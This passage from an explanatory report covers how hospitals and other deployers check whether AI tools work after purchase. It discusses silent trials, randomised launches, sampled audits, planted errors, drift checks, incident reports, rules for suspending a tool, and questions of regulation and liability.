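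In a silent trial, the hospital pays for the software and the checking for weeks or months before anyone benefits. It also has to decide beforehand what staff should do if they find a warning in the hidden output about a patient in immediate danger. Even a well-run silent trial cannot show how nurses will react to the alerts.

Methods for silent trials differ widely, according to MedBound Times' *Calls for Global Guidelines for Safer AI Use in Medicine*. An international project called CANAIRI is writing guidance. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, told mivision that she would like silent trials to become mandatory. But without an agreed method, a hospital could meet such a requirement with a short trial and a lenient measure of performance.

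### Staged and randomised launches

An accurate tool may still fail to improve anyone's work. To test whether it helps, a deployer can first switch it on for randomly chosen wards or staff and compare their results with everyone else's.

In a 2025 trial at UCLA Health, Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors to use one of two AI scribes or none. Doctors with Nabla's scribe cut the time they spent on notes by about 10% compared with doctors who had no scribe. The reduction with Microsoft's scribe was under 2% and could have been due to chance. A health system that knew only that doctors like scribes would have had no basis for choosing between the two.

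A staged launch also lets the deployer fix problems along the way. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) describes an assistant that warned clinicians at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi about possible mistakes. At first, clinicians who could see the warnings left serious ones unresolved about as often as clinicians who couldn't, in roughly 35% to 40% of visits. Penda then coached staff and tracked how they responded, and the rate fell to about 20% among those with the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in that group, but patients' reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI, whose model the assistant used, took part in the study.

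A trial can count errors that nobody noticed at the time if it follows participants for long enough. In Sweden's MASAI trial, about 106,000 women had breast screening with or without AI support. The researchers then counted the cancers that appeared between screening rounds, some of which the first reading may have missed. The rates, published in 2026, were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This is good evidence that using AI did not cause more cancers to be missed.

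To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 8%, a hospital would need about 3,200 patients in each group, and more if it assigned whole wards instead of individual patients. Few deployers can run a trial of that size. Doctors who move between wards can also carry habits they learned from the tool into the comparison group. Published trials may not be representative, because successful ones may be more likely to be published. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, covers 86 trials. About four in five reported success on their main measure, and most took place at a single centre.

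### Regular audits

After launch, the deployer can have someone check a random sample of outputs each month. This audit can correct the belief that a tool makes almost no mistakes, but only if the sample is large enough. The table uses the earlier formula for the chance of a clean result, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and assumes an error rate (*p*) of 2% and a reviewer who needs five minutes per output.

| Outputs checked | Errors expected | Chance of finding none | Reviewer's time |
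|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 36% | About 4 hours |
| 150 | 3 | 5% | 12.5 hours |
| 300 | 6 | 0.2% | 25 hours |

If 2% of a system's outputs contain errors, a manager who checks 50 outputs has more than a one in three chance of finding none. Checking 150 outputs lowers that chance to 5%, but it rises to 22% if reviewers miss half of the errors. If they find three errors in 150 outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate is about 0.4% to 5.7%.

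The choice of sample matters as much as its size. A hospital that audits only alerts will not find the patients its tool missed, so it also needs to check some patients who had no alert. A law firm would learn most from internal memos, because no opponent checks them. Rare but dangerous errors may need a separate sample drawn from the riskiest cases, such as notes that change the dose of a drug.

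### Usage, acceptance and planted errors

The figures a deployer has tend to be counts of log-ins and accepted suggestions, because software can collect them easily. These counts do not measure accuracy. If a tool is wrong 5% of the time, a department that catches every error accepts 95% of its output, while one that reads nothing accepts 100%. Satisfaction ratings have the same weakness, because staff who skip the checks save the most time and may be the most satisfied.

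Low acceptance is also hard to interpret. SmartBrief's *Healthcare AI's next challenge isn't adoption. It's reliability*, an opinion piece, describes a meeting at which a chief medical officer opened a tool's log and found that doctors had reversed more than 40% of its recommendations over six months. Nobody had raised it. The tool may have been bad, or the doctors may have been too sceptical. A reversal rate this high is a good reason to check a sample of the reversed cases, which is the only way to tell.

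Deployers often rely on human review to catch the tool's errors. Marcus Schabacker, who heads the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, questioned this reliance at a conference in November 2026. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports his example of a clinician who must look at every X-ray an AI has read. A clinician can meet that requirement with a brief glance, so the hospital cannot tell from compliance alone how often reviewers catch serious errors.

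One way to measure this is to plant errors. Airports do it with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then tells the screener it was a test. A hospital could put a wrong dose or a missing allergy into 40 of a scribe's drafts and count how many the doctors correct. If they correct 24, they catch 60%. If the scribe itself makes serious errors in 2% of 10,000 drafts, and doctors catch those equally well, then:

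errors left in the record = 10,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.60) = 80

With only 40 planted errors, the real number could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 110. That range is still far more informative than an acceptance rate.

A planted error could reach a patient, so the software has to reverse it before the note becomes final. Staff may also resent the test. The results could make reviewers seem better than they are, because staff may read more carefully when they know a test is going on, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Planting errors also makes them more common, and people tend to overlook things they rarely see. The experiments that gave doctors wrong advice used much the same method, but they tested volunteers on written cases rather than busy staff at the end of a shift. A law firm can run the test without risk to clients by putting a false quotation into an old memo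 and asking a colleague to review it.

### Drift checks

Drift is a change in a tool's performance over time as data, practice or the software changes. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, notes that it can affect models that hospitals validated before launch. Penn Medicine in Philadelphia had an algorithm that prompted doctors to talk to cancer patients about their end-of-life wishes. According to Scientific American, a routine check revealed that during the pandemic the algorithm got seven percentage points worse at predicting who would die. Ravi Parikh, who studied it, believes that other algorithms also got worse, and said that many institutions do not routinely monitor theirs.

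The University of Michigan's hospital deactivated its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020 because of drift. COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients, and the model was raising too many false alarms (Finlayson et al., *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2021). Staff could see this problem without an audit because it produced more alerts. They might not have noticed if the model had begun to miss patients with sepsis instead.

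The easiest way to check for drift is to count alerts each week and look into any sudden change. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but a flu outbreak can raise the count when nothing is wrong with the tool, and a tool can get worse while the count stays the same. A deployer can also rerun a fixed set of test cases whenever the vendor updates the software. In June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy that calls for yearly reviews of the AI tools health insurers use in reviewing care, and for audits after significant changes to those tools.

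Repeated audits are the most direct check, but they can be slow to detect a change. Suppose a hospital checks 150 outputs a month and investigates if it finds seven or more errors. While the tool's error rate stays at 2%, about 3% of months will produce a false alarm. If the rate doubles to 4%, the audit has a 39% chance of catching the change in the first month and a 78% chance within three.

Local testing and ongoing monitoring require staff, whose cost is seldom included in a tool's price. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, posed a hypothetical to Scientific American, asking whether AI that improves care would be viable if it "increases the cost of care by 20%".

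### Incident reports

Incident reports can reveal errors that nobody thought to test for, but they are a poor guide to how often errors happen. If a tool produces 10,000 outputs, 200 of them wrong, and users report 5% of the errors, the log contains ten reports. A manager who divides ten by 10,000 gets an error rate of 0.1%, when the true rate is 2%.

Trends in the log can also mislead. If the hospital encourages reporting and staff go from reporting 5% of errors to 10%, the number of logged errors doubles even though the tool has not changed. If staff tire of reporting, the tool will seem to improve. A hospital that knows from an audit that about 200 errors occurred can work out what share staff reported and correct for changes in reporting.

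TechTarget (2026) cites ECRI's explanation that staff under-report when the reporting system is too complicated or they fear blame. Staff may also not know that something went wrong. In an ECRI survey of 124 people, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small and the survey did not check the errors, but most respondents were managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance, whose job is to know about such errors.

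### A rule for switching the tool off

A deployer can measure a bad tool for years without acting on the results. Sarah Matt, a doctor who hosts a podcast on clinical AI, describes a pattern in which the results are mixed four or five months after launch, the vendor offers a plan to fix the problems, and the evaluation period starts again. She recommends writing specific exit criteria before the tool goes live. Alaap Shah, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, advises clients to think about what would make them walk away from an AI deal, since healthcare organisations find it very hard to leave a records system once it is in place.

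A workable rule needs two steps, because one bad month may be chance. A hospital could audit 600 more outputs if it finds seven errors in the monthly sample of 150, and suspend the tool if it finds more than 24 errors in those 600. A tool that was still wrong 2% of the time would almost never fail this audit, and one that was wrong 6% of the time nearly always would. The audit would take about 50 hours.

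Health Data Management recommends that a hospital decide in advance who can override the tool at once, who can suspend it across a unit, and who can declare it safe to restart. Staff also need a way to work without the tool while it is suspended, which gets harder the longer they have depended on it.

A rule based on accuracy alone could lead a hospital to remove a tool that does some good. In MetroHealth's randomised trial, patients benefited from a sepsis alert that was often wrong. It is better to compare how staff do with the tool and without it, and a hospital that launched the tool in stages will already have measured how they do without it.

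### How findings reach other buyers

A hospital that finds a high error rate in a tool corrects only its own belief about it. If the hospital keeps the tool, the vendor can still list it as a customer.

ECRI offers one way to pass on the warning. It has run a free, confidential service for reporting problems with medical devices since 1972, and in 2026 it extended the service to AI errors, including those staff caught before they reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report and tells the sender what it found. According to ECRI's *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem*, if it believes a specific hazard exists, it notifies the manufacturer and may publish an alert. By November it had begun to receive AI reports. It is too early to know how many vendors will fix their products as a result, and a voluntary service will miss most errors for the same reasons an internal log does.

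The AHA (2025) told the FDA that the form that manufacturers use to report problems has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths, but none for AI-specific faults, such as a mismatch between a model's training data and its patients. ECRI (2026) announced in December that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Schabacker said ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop the method, but gave no timetable.

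The FDA's authority also stops at medical devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices and finds no sign that any use generative AI, the kind that hospitals have adopted fastest. The AHA wants vendors to monitor the devices they sell and tell users how they are performing, but it asked the FDA to exempt decision support that clinicians review independently. That exemption assumes the review works, which planted errors would test. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's actual risk, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026).

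The EU's AI Act will go further for high-risk systems. Article 72 requires vendors to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system, and to suspend it and inform the vendor and the authorities if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Vendors must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. These duties, like the Act's accuracy declarations, will not cover hiring software before December 2027. Other customers should hear if a vendor has to correct or withdraw a system, but the Act does not require anyone to tell them about an ordinary error rate that one hospital measured.

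A buyer can use its contract to fill some of the gap. Besides the testing and audit rights described earlier, it can ask for the right to keep the outputs it needs for an audit and to publish the results. It can also require the vendor to announce updates in advance and to report serious faults that other customers find. The last term would help most, because the vendor is the only party that hears from every customer.

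### Who pays when the tool is wrong

Vendors will look harder for errors if they have to pay for them, but contracts often protect them from paying. Bettelheim describes an Alabama lawsuit over the death of a patient who had been screened with a tool for detecting heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A vendor with such a licence can advertise a tool as reliable and leave the legal risk to the people who rely on it.

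In autumn 2026 the AMA proposed dividing responsibility among doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. It argued that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when so much of the system is outside their control, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which determine who pays for a claim.

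In November the AMA called for laws to protect doctors who use an AI product as intended. It wants developers to carry liability insurance and disclose performance data, and it wants hospitals and others to be responsible for harm from tools they require doctors to use.

The AMA represents doctors, so its position is unsurprising, but it has a point. A doctor often cannot tell that a recommendation is based on an outdated diagnosis or incomplete lab results, whereas the hospital and the vendor can test for such faults. However, a doctor with no liability has less reason to read the output carefully. A law could avoid this by protecting doctors only from errors that a reasonable check would not have caught, although courts would then have to decide what counts as reasonable.

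Hospitals can seek similar protection by contract. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* warns that vendors may resist a broad promise to cover customers' losses. A vendor that refuses may simply be cautious, but a buyer could ask why it should be more confident in the product than the vendor is.

### Deployers too small to test

The AHA says that some hospitals, particularly rural ones, lack the staff to monitor AI, and that many of these have not deployed it. Hospitals that have deployed it can pool their test results. A hospital that checks 15 outputs from a tool with a 2% error rate has a 74% chance of finding no errors. If 20 hospitals each check 15 outputs and combine the results, that chance falls to 0.2%. AMIA, an association of health informatics specialists, asked the FDA to support such sharing across institutions, according to its *Washington Download* (2025).

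Radiology already has a shared service, the American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry, which collects the output of imaging tools from many sites and compares it with radiologists' reports. A small hospital can use it to see whether its results differ from other sites' without designing its own study. But checking a tool against radiologists' reports can overstate the tool's accuracy if the radiologists saw its output before writing their reports.

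Schabacker advises buyers to find out who else uses a device when no shared results exist, consider whether those places are comparable and get an independent assessment if they can. A buyer should ask each reference customer what it tested, on how many cases and what it found, because a customer can adopt a device and be happy with it without having tested it.

A lawyer in solo practice needs no audit, because she can look up every citation before she files. A small employer can't check a hiring tool as easily, because detecting a correlation of 0.3 between the tool's scores and job performance takes about 85 hires. A firm that hires five people a year would need 17 years to reach that number, and the vendor would have replaced the software long before then.
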